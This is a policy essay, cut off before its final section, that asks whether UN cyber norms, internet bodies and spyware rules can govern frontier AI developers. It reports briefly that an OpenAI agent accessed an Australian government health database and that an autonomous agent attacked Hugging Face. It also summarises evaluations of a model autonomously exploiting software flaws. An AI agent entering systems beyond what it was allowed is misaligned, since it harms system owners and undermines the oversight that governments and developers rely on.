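# Where cyber and internet governance precedents fail for frontier AI

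## Cyber norms, internet bodies and frontier AI: what is being compared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. Governments have little experience of governing anything like it, so people who draft proposals tend to look for older arrangements that worked. They often turn to two. One is a series of United Nations talks, held since 2004, on how states should behave in cyberspace. The other is the loosely connected group of technical bodies that keeps the internet running. Veterans of both have written many of the proposals, and they bring relevant experience but perhaps also a bias toward their own institutions.

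### The UN talks on cyberspace

The talks began in small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which study a difficult subject for the UN and send recommendations to the Secretary-General. Six GGEs negotiated on cyber conduct between 2004 and 2021, and the most productive reported in 2015. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) recounts that 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that year on a set of voluntary, non-binding norms. One of the eleven norms asks states to exchange information and help each other prosecute criminals and terrorists who use digital technology. RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the 2015 agreement as the high point of the whole effort.

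The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) opened the same discussions to every UN member state, at first alongside the last GGE and then on its own until July 2025. Its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in July 2026. The Mechanism decides by consensus, which in practice gives every state a veto, and it inherits the eleven norms unchanged. AI was outside the OEWG's mandate but may become part of the Mechanism's work. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the Mechanism's first chair also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that held its inaugural session in Geneva in July 2026.

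### The bodies that run the internet

Nobody governs the internet as a whole. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body of engineers, writes the internet's core protocols, the shared rules that let machines from different makers exchange data. Anyone can take part, and decisions are made by rough consensus, which means the group must address every objection but can proceed even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. The IETF cannot order anyone to use its standards, and networks adopt them for their own reasons.

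The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and other identifiers that must be unique, so that a web address leads to the same site everywhere. The US government created it as a non-profit in 1998 and, according to Analysys Mason's *The internet is governed by no one and everyone*, had fully given up control of it by 2016. The UN convenes the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), where ministers, companies, engineers and campaigners meet only for discussion and take on no new obligations.

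Insiders call this arrangement multi-stakeholder. Chatham House, the London institute, describes the ideal as policy that all interested parties develop from the bottom up and on an equal footing, and adds that ICANN has fallen short of it in practice. Russia, China and Iran favour talks between governments instead. Proposals that cite "cyber norms" and "internet governance" together gloss over this difference in who decides. In the UN talks, states make the decisions and everyone else has to ask for admission, while at the IETF a government's engineer is one participant among many.

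### Frontier AI, hosted and open

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. A single general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract or plan an experiment. An agent is such a model with tools and permission to use them, so it can browse the web, run code or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models. Some scholars include danger in the definition of frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, uses the term for highly capable models that could pose a severe risk to public safety. It seems better to leave risk out of the definition, since the level of danger is part of the dispute.

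A developer's oversight of a model depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts, so the developer has records of its use and can review a suspicious customer's requests or close the account. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer seeing the use. In a February 2026 comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld observed that a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already run open models good enough for a wide range of legal and illegal tasks, and that copies of the weights are on hard drives around the world. Models that small are not frontier AI, but nobody can recall an open-weight model of any size once it has been released.

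### Who wants to borrow what

In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argue at length for cyber policy as a precedent for AI governance. Others look to aviation or nuclear power, but they argue that cyber policy has had to deal with a technology that changes as fast as AI does and shares much of its foundations. They wrote the report for the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a 2018 initiative that brings together governments, companies and civil society, and timed it for the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

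The report draws on five workshops with cybersecurity practitioners and policy experts, held between December 2024 and February 2025, and a four-week survey of the Paris Call community. Fifty people answered the survey, from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and a third of them rated their own AI expertise as basic. Microsoft and the security companies Trend Micro and WithSecure helped fund the forum behind the report and contributed to the report's contents. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but they reflect only what people in cyber policy think of cyber policy.

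Rice and Lindsey Curtet credit cyber policy with four achievements:

- Forums that work by consensus, such as the GGE and the OEWG, have built some trust between states and agreed on norms.
- States accept that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, though they differ on how.
- Companies, researchers and civil society have gained a larger part in policymaking.
- Narrow, practical formats have delivered day-to-day cooperation. Among them are the networks of emergency response teams, a 68-member initiative against ransomware, and an INTERPOL centre that has sent more than 800 reports to police in over 150 countries since 2017.

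They contrast these with four challenges. Multilateral talks take years and tend to end in voluntary norms. Governments struggle to rank threats that keep changing. Rules and standards have multiplied without a common baseline, so they overlap and sometimes conflict. Enforcement is weak, partly because attacks are hard to attribute and partly because states and companies disclose so little.

The achievements and challenges in the two lists are linked, so anyone who copies an achievement should expect the challenge that comes with it. Consensus is listed as an achievement and slowness as a challenge, but the process is slow largely because it requires consensus. Similarly, non-governmental groups participate more than they once did, but in the UN talks they are still mostly observers, by the authors' own account.

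Rice and Lindsey Curtet set themselves a more serious limit by covering only adversarial use, where somebody turns AI to a deliberately harmful purpose, and putting aside malfunctions and wider effects on society. Within that limit, their main judgement that AI was unlikely to change the basic nature of cyber risk in the short term was reasonable for early 2025. They relied on reports in which Google and OpenAI described hostile groups using their models for research, troubleshooting and writing, with no new kind of attack. Those reports concern models that the two companies host, and there can be no equivalent for a copy on a private machine. But their passage on agents is hard to keep within that limit, because they concede that harmful actions might arise without anybody intending them, and that it would then be unclear what responsible behaviour in cyberspace means. Cyber norms presuppose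 a culprit, and there is not obviously one when an agent does damage while pursuing a harmless instruction.

Technical proposals have a different aim. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* is a Communications of the ACM blog post by Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google, who co-designed the internet's core protocols. They see AI splitting into silos and call for an "IETF for AI" to write common standards for agents and models, with neutral registries to manage shared resources such as model identifiers and agent IDs. They are mostly concerned with fragmentation, but they also discuss reliability and would like AI systems to recover from errors much as the internet resends lost data. The post does not cover companies that train dangerous models, or who would stop them.

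Konstantinos Komaitis, a long-time internet policy specialist, has drawn different lessons for AI from internet governance at different times. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) drew lessons about participation, calling for a wide range of parties, the inclusion of the Global South from the start, and a real voice for civil society. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) responds to a call by more than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and for exploring a new international institution. Komaitis supports the testing but is hesitant about the institution, preferring the internet's division of labour, in which separate organisations handle separate functions and common standards connect them.

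### Doubts from people who did the work

Some of the sharpest objections to applying internet governance precedents to AI come from within internet governance. Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025) records a June 2025 IGF session on the subject. One of the moderators opened with Cerf's remark from the year before that the internet and AI are "two different beasts". When the session discussed regulation, Cerf spoke of risk to users and liability for providers, which are matters for legislators and courts more than for a standards body.

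William Drake, who took part in the internet governance fights of twenty years earlier, did not expect American and Chinese AI companies to "join an AI engineering task force and hum their support" for voluntary standards. (The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, gauges agreement at its meetings by having participants hum.) More fundamentally, Drake thought it unclear which parts of AI absolutely require coordination, and he warned against assuming an answer. States made rules for radio because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other, and for telephone networks because the networks had to connect.

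Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google or Meta would agree to restrict themselves, and recalled that the domain name companies agreed to negotiate because they feared strong competition rules from the US government. Andrew Campling preferred to start from the lessons of social media rather than the internet. He noted that in social media a few dominant companies join collaborative schemes only when it benefits them, and he wanted to build on a legal duty of care and the precautionary principle.

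In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, Charles Mok, a trustee of the Internet Society, attributes the success of internet governance to a lucky combination of circumstances: a research network about to go commercial, a US government that wanted to hand over its administration, and a community of pioneers ready to take it on. It also helped that domain names have to be unique, so somebody has to keep a register and can fund the institution by charging for each name. People wanted one internet, but Mok remarks that hardly anyone wants "one world, one AI". Datysgeld makes a similar point about control: everyone who wants to be found online needs the single root of the domain name system, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model, retrain it and get around a policy they dislike.

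Mok still sees lessons in the internet's example. In Mok's view, AI governance lacks the bottom-up sharing of power that internet governance had from the start, and should find its own way to develop it.

### The test of conditions

To judge whether a cyber or internet governance precedent applies to frontier AI, it is more useful to ask what conditions made the original mechanism work than to list similarities and differences. The precedent can carry over if those conditions also hold for frontier AI and fails if any of them is missing, regardless of how similar the two cases look.

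A public library can get its books back by charging for late returns because it knows who took each book. If neighbours put up an open bookshelf in the park and announced the same fine, it would have no effect. The shelf also lends books, but nobody writes down who takes them. A workshop that lends out drills and keeps a register could easily adopt the fine.

In Drake's radio example, parties agreed on frequencies because each one's transmissions would suffer unless the others held back. The question is whether frontier developers or their governments depend on one another's restraint in the same way. Rice and Lindsey Curtet propose a five-step procedure for checking whether an existing cyber framework covers a given AI risk, how well it does so, and whether adapting it would cost less than building a new one. The procedure is sensible for AI-assisted hacking, but it omits the conditions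 the framework needs in order to work.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering by features such as the resources a technology requires, the harm it could do and whether it has physical parts that can be monitored. Vermeer concludes that the internet's governance model may suit AI that poses minimal risks, but this is the AI that least needs governing. The conclusion also concerns the model as a whole, and individual practices can be adopted separately. For example, incident reporting might transfer to AI even if the IETF's way of making standards does not.

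It is also useful to find where a precedent fails. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and argues that discovering why a successful policy would not work in the new setting is itself a lesson. A failure can also show what to build, because the conditions that caused it can be changed. For example, a law could require a developer to keep records that it would otherwise delete.

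The test has an unavoidable weakness, because any list of the conditions behind a success is partly a judgement about what mattered. Mok may be right that ICANN needed a US government willing to give up control, but nobody can rerun the 1990s with a less willing government to check.

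## Norms written for states, and capability held by companies

The eleven norms are promises that governments have made to one another, and no court enforces them. They are supposed to work because each government expects the others to keep them. When one government breaks a norm, the others can point out that it accepted the rule and punish it, for example with a public accusation, sanctions or an end to cooperation. The norms set no penalties, so any punishment depends on whether other governments care enough to act.

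States have had fair success in agreeing on norms. The General Assembly welcomed the 2015 text without a vote and called on all members to follow it. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) found no state on record as opposing the norms, though Cuba, Iran and Russia are among those that have questioned their legitimacy or effectiveness. The last GGE explained each norm at length in its *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (United Nations, 2021). It said that norms in general reflect "the expectations of the international community" and do not forbid anything international law otherwise allows.

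Cyber norms need the parties capable of causing the damage to be among those who promised not to. They are like an agreement among neighbours not to play loud music after eleven. Nobody can fine a neighbour who breaks it, but the others will complain and may stop doing that neighbour favours. If the noise comes from a bar whose owner never joined the agreement, the neighbours have no promise to hold the owner to.

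### The eleven norms, applied to a developer

The first two columns below condense the experts' wording. The third is an extrapolation to frontier developers, whom the UN text does not address.

| Norm | What a state should do | Nearest equivalent for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | | |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts | Stop known misuse of the models it hosts |
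| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Protect users' data and refuse unlawful surveillance work |
| (f) | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure | Keep its agents from disrupting hospitals, power and water |
| (k) | Not attack other states' emergency response teams, or misuse its own | Keep its agents out of those teams' systems |
| **Cooperation** | | |
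| (a) | Work with other states on security and stability | Join common safety work |
| (b) | Weigh all the evidence before assigning blame for an incident | Keep the records an investigator would need |
| (d) | Exchange information and help prosecute criminals and terrorists | Report criminal users, including to foreign police |
| (h) | Answer requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack | Answer a foreign government whose hospital an agent is attacking |
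| **Protection** | | |
| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Secure its data centres and model weights |
| (i) | Keep supply chains sound and curb the spread of malicious tools | Build in no hidden functions, and control who gets dangerous capabilities |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws | Report the flaws its models find to whoever can fix them |

Most of the third column is uncontroversial, and developers already do some of it. But the norms do not require developers to do any of it, because every duty in them falls on a state.

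Rewriting the norms of restraint to address companies would not be enough. Under norm (f), a state must not conduct or knowingly support activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Companies have few obligations under international law. The norm also covers only intentional damage, so even a government whose own AI agent accidentally disabled a water utility could say that it had kept the norm.

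Norm (c) depends on what a government knows. The experts expect a state to take reasonable and feasible steps against wrongful activity on its territory once it learns of the activity or receives notice of it in good faith (lawyers discuss this as due diligence). They do not expect it to monitor everything. When a hosted model is misused, the developer knows, but the developer's government may hear of it late or never. Nobody may know about the misuse of an open-weight model.

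The cooperation norms are written for governments dealing with other governments. If an AI agent on a server in California were attacking a country's hospitals, that country's health ministry would write to the US government, which would then have to ask the company. The United Nations experts partly allow for this by saying that a state may ask private companies to help it respond, but they do not say that the companies should answer.

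Norm (i) comes closest to a rule about frontier AI, because it concerns the spread of malicious tools. The experts suggest that states require vendors to build security into their products, and that states consider independent certification. Under norm (j), they suggest curbing the trade in software flaws. They thought of companies as suppliers to regulate or helpers to call on, and did not have in mind a company with an ability that most governments lack. A frontier model is also not a malicious tool in the sense of norm (i), because the same skill that lets an attacker break into a browser also lets the browser's maker find and fix the flaw.

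### How states have dealt with private sellers

Companies hold power in cyberspace as well as in AI. They own most of the infrastructure that hackers attack and employ many of the people who defend it. They also sell spyware and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traced the connections between 435 entities in 42 countries in the spyware market alone.

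But the strongest offensive units belonged to states. The 25 countries represented in the last GGE included the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so several of the governments most able to break the norms helped write the guidance on them. Spyware sellers, which were not represented, are the closest equivalent in cyber policy to frontier AI developers, because they are private companies selling a capability that many governments could not build. How states have treated them is probably the best available test of whether norms can constrain a company.

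The main attempt is the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in 2024. In April 2025 the Pall Mall Process (2025) agreed a voluntary Code of Practice for States, and the UK government counts more than 27 countries as supporters. The code cites norms (c), (d), (e), (i) and (j), and lists what a government can do about a company:

- It can license exports only to a specific end user, for a defined and lawful purpose.
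- It can exclude irresponsible sellers from government contracts.
- It can prosecute people who profit from abuse, or restrict their finances and travel.

These are real powers, but many of the commitments go no further than "exploring opportunities" to use them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* identifies two gaps. Governments may still buy high-risk spyware, and they need not tell a software maker when they buy or exploit an unknown flaw in its product.

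Guidelines for the sellers followed in November 2026. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reported that fourteen governments adopted them. The guidelines call for companies to vet their customers, build in safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. Companies face no penalty for ignoring them, and the endorsements came from governments, not industry bodies. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reported that the United States backed the guidelines and that human rights groups thought they fell short. *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) had called for a binding framework two months earlier.

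The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) reports little evidence so far that any signatory of the code has changed its behaviour, and finds that spyware companies or their infrastructure remain in seven signatories, including the United States, France and Germany. The Accord represents technology companies, whose products spyware breaks into, so it has a stake in the issue. The code also accepts lawful sales, so a seller's presence in a country does not in itself violate it. Still, states took nine years after agreeing the norms to start work on private sellers, and eleven to produce guidelines that do not bind those sellers.

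The conditions for influencing spyware sellers were also fairly good, because they sell an expensive product to a limited number of buyers, mainly governments. Martin notes that any pressure should come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. A frontier developer sells mostly to businesses and the public, so the threat of losing government contracts is weaker. A licence that names the end user and the purpose makes sense for a tool sold to one police force, but hardly for a general-purpose model with millions of users, and not at all for a model whose weights anyone can download. However, vetting and monitoring should be easier for the developer of a hosted model than for a spyware company, because every request passes through the developer's servers.

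### Mythos Preview and the evidence on capability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at hacking. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access and set up Project Glasswing so that selected companies could use the model to repair their own software before others had similar models.

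A developer has reasons to exaggerate, so it helps that a government body tested the model. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any of these exercises before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, and it estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16.

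The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and drew no conclusion about how it might do against well-defended ones.

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of the US government's classified systems. Warner cited General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Warner's account is second-hand, and later details make it less alarming. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official confirms that the model identified flaws within hours, but says this does not mean it could exploit them in that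 time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* adds that this was an authorised internal test, in which Mythos worked alongside other tools. The NSA declined to comment.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most careful attempt to answer that question from public evidence. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). It also cites a later result from the British institute, in which the version released in April completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute's first evaluation had reported a failure on that network.

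The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

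Other companies besides Anthropic have these capabilities. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government in June that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In February, the AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. This strengthens the case for norms that place duties on companies, and a rule aimed at Anthropic alone would miss most of the capability.

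This evidence does not show that a company can now out-hack a state. An operation against a serious target also needs intelligence about it, hidden infrastructure and people prepared to wait for months, and state agencies still have all of those. Outsiders also cannot know what models the agencies have built in secret. But on the public evidence, the best AI for this work comes from companies, and the US government used a company's programme to test what such AI could do to the government's own secret networks.

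### Two rooms at the UN

Companies and other non-state groups may attend the Global Mechanism's formal sessions if they are accredited and no state objects. An objecting state need not give a reason, and the organisation has no formal appeal. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that 92 organisations applied for the first substantive session in July 2026 and that states blocked 50 of them. Russia objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar's own organisations were among those blocked, but other participants also complained. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which calls the number of objections unprecedented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it.

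Some states have defended Russia's side of the argument. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from the UN's disarmament research institute, records their view that the agreed rules permitted the objections and that the objections helped keep politics out of the discussions. States also vetoed Russian organisations in the earlier talks. Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns* lists the security company Kaspersky and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations among those vetoed, along with Microsoft and Chatham House.

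Accredited organisations get little time to speak. According to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), 14 of them asked to speak and the chair gave each four minutes. ICANN explained how it deals with the misuse of domain names. The Moscow institute, now accredited, argued for binding treaties over voluntary norms. Blocked organisations can still join the Mechanism's informal thematic groups, but states negotiate the text in the formal sessions.

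Two months later, on 23 September, AI company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, addressed the Security Council. France held the presidency and convened the meeting, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as telling the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

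Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast systems for reporting incidents. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify commitments. Delangue, whose company had suffered an attack in July involving an autonomous agent, suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what their agents do.

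The two meetings are only partly comparable, because accreditation gives an organisation a continuing place in a negotiation, whereas the Council heard three executives for an afternoon. Still, the executives spoke to foreign ministers about frontier AI at the UN's most powerful body, while organisations that had worked on cyber norms for years could not enter the room where states discuss them. Neither arrangement imposed any duty on a company. Even if governments granted every request from the September meeting, they would still have to write the rules themselves and decide how to bind the companies.

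### Passing the duty down through national law

One reply is that it doesn't matter that no developer signed anything, because international rules normally reach companies through states. Governments make promises to one another and then pass laws that bind their own companies. The experts' guidance on norm (i) already consists largely of recommendations for such laws, and the Pall Mall code takes the same approach.

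The reply holds for a state that hosts a developer. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order was unwarranted, but the Associated Press reports that the company complied by switching off both models for all its customers. No UN norm has produced a result this quickly. The order also shows that a host state uses this power for its own ends. Customers in other countries lost the models too, and their governments had no say in it.

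Australia has had the opposite experience. On the day of the Security Council meeting, its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australia can investigate, apply its laws to what happened on its systems, and complain to the US government. It has no direct power over how OpenAI trains or tests its agents in the United States. The threat of being shut out of a very large market might sway a company, but most countries can't make that threat credibly.

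Passing the duty down to companies should in one respect be easier for frontier AI than for spyware. The spyware trade spans dozens of countries, and the states behind the Pall Mall code worried that sellers would move to wherever the rules were loosest. Reuters calls the United States and China the two dominant players in AI development, so two sets of national laws could cover most frontier developers. Every other country would then depend on what those two governments chose to enact. The US government has little wish to share that choice. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance".

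A norm could help the other countries if it stated what a host owes them, such as prompt notice when a developer on its territory learns that its agent has broken into their systems. Existing norms cover this only in part, for instance through the duty to answer requests for help. A new norm would need consensus. In 2024 the chair of the OEWG invited suggestions for new norms, and some of the responses concerned AI. Kastelic lists the proposed norms that lacked the support to enter the group's final report. At the Global Mechanism's July session, by UNIDIR's account, delegations named AI among their top concerns, mainly because it makes attackers faster and lets less skilled ones join in. There were also requests that the Mechanism avoid duplicating other UN discussions on governing AI.

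## How governments reach capability that companies hold

A government that hosts a frontier developer can give it orders, but it first has to know what the developer's models can do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. Governments are more used to finding such weaknesses themselves, and the United States has a procedure for those its agencies find.

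### When the state finds the flaw

An agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into foreign computers. US officials make that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the rules in November 2017, and Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* puts this down partly to allegations that attackers had exploited flaws the government was withholding. Under the charter issued by the United States Government (2017), the process runs roughly as follows:

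1. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, and those with a stake have five business days to accept or dispute the first agency's recommendation.
3. If they disagree, a board of officials weighs the case. It considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence the flaw could yield, and how the choice would affect companies and allies.
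4. The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority vote. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the government normally tells the maker within seven business days. If it chooses secrecy, it looks at the case again each year.

Officials are supposed to disclose a flaw unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026) argues that the process leans toward secrecy in practice. The NSA said in 2015 that it had released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but the percentage doesn't show how valuable the rest were. Officials make the decision, and the company whose product has the flaw may never learn that they made one.

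### When a company finds it

Encryption works because anyone without the key would have to solve a mathematical problem that would take any existing computer far too long. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics "in recent months". The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

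| Step | Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Cryptography case |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the weakness | A government agency | Two companies, separately |
| Who hears of it next | Other agencies | The US government, because the companies reported it |
| Who weighs disclosure | A board of officials | The companies and the government together |
| Who has the last word | The board, subject to appeal | Unknown to the public |
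| What outsiders get | Full details for the maker, or nothing | A general warning, without the methods |

The companies say only that they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Press reports suggest that the government pushed harder than "consulted" implies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA then issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

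*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small, closed team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. In a statement the next day, the companies defended the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing down legitimate labs would not stop adversaries.

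VandeHei also writes that the labs have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is compatible with the companies' statement, since a weakness may greatly reduce the computing power an attack needs and still leave the requirement very high.

It is doubtful that the equities process would have covered this case. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of an unknown flaw in information systems. That wording might cover a company's report, but Soghoian thinks it probably excludes attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The process is also poorly suited to such attacks. A single maker can usually fix a software flaw with an update, but a weakness in a common algorithm forces everyone who uses it to switch, which takes years. Publishing the method would help attackers in the meantime. However, two companies found weaknesses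 independently, so a third might too. An agency that keeps a flaw secret is relying on nobody else finding it, which seems unlikely when several labs are running similar models.

### What the agencies told everyone else

The official statements differed in tone. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography and called the danger to systems protecting sensitive information significant. The same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and that "there is no immediate threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption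 threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse expected the matter to remain a concern for national security agencies and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC did not change its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems are due to move by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse insisted that the dates were not optional.

Some of the difference comes from the audience. The NSA was addressing people who run classified networks, whose equipment may stay in service for decades. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) takes the joint statement to be for the general public. He notes that a threat could be immediate without being widespread if only a few organisations could afford the attack. Whitehouse's wording is more reassuring because it drops the second condition, that the threat be widespread.

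None of these agencies named the broken or weakened algorithms, so outsiders studied the NSA's list of methods that operators should look for and remove. Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web connections, were probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the list implied, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified larger curves and keys. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that US national security systems are not currently allowed to use any of the listed methods. Two sources later told the Financial Times that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, another common method, which is consistent with Valsorda's inference but does not confirm it.

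Other governments had a similar problem. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, but Whitehouse still said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". Germany's cybersecurity agency called for stronger encryption on 3 December, according to Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission shared the American concern and that German authorities might have to shorten their deadlines. They may have known more than they said. A government with no private briefing had to decide which systems to replace first using the same list that two specialists had read differently. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, was better placed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes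 its chief executive as saying that the company had been briefed.

### Requests and promises

The US government got this information without passing a law, and the companies' statement mentions no legal duty to report. A request to pause research is not binding, but it can carry weight when it comes from an agency with so much influence over the companies' business. VandeHei reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Such pressure can work within days, but outsiders cannot check what the agency asked for, whether the companies complied, or whether it treated competing companies alike.

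The public counterpart is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for AI in general, and federal agencies now use it in their warnings. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

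The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before anyone has to define good controls. An auditor can still do useful work in that month, such as checking whether a company follows its own rules. But the accord gives the government no power to make a company hand over audit findings or delay a model. If a company publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, consumer protection authorities might be able to treat the promise as deceptive, though this would be a slow way to deal with a dangerous model. The accord also doesn't cover developers that did not sign it, including all Chinese developers.

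### What the bills would add

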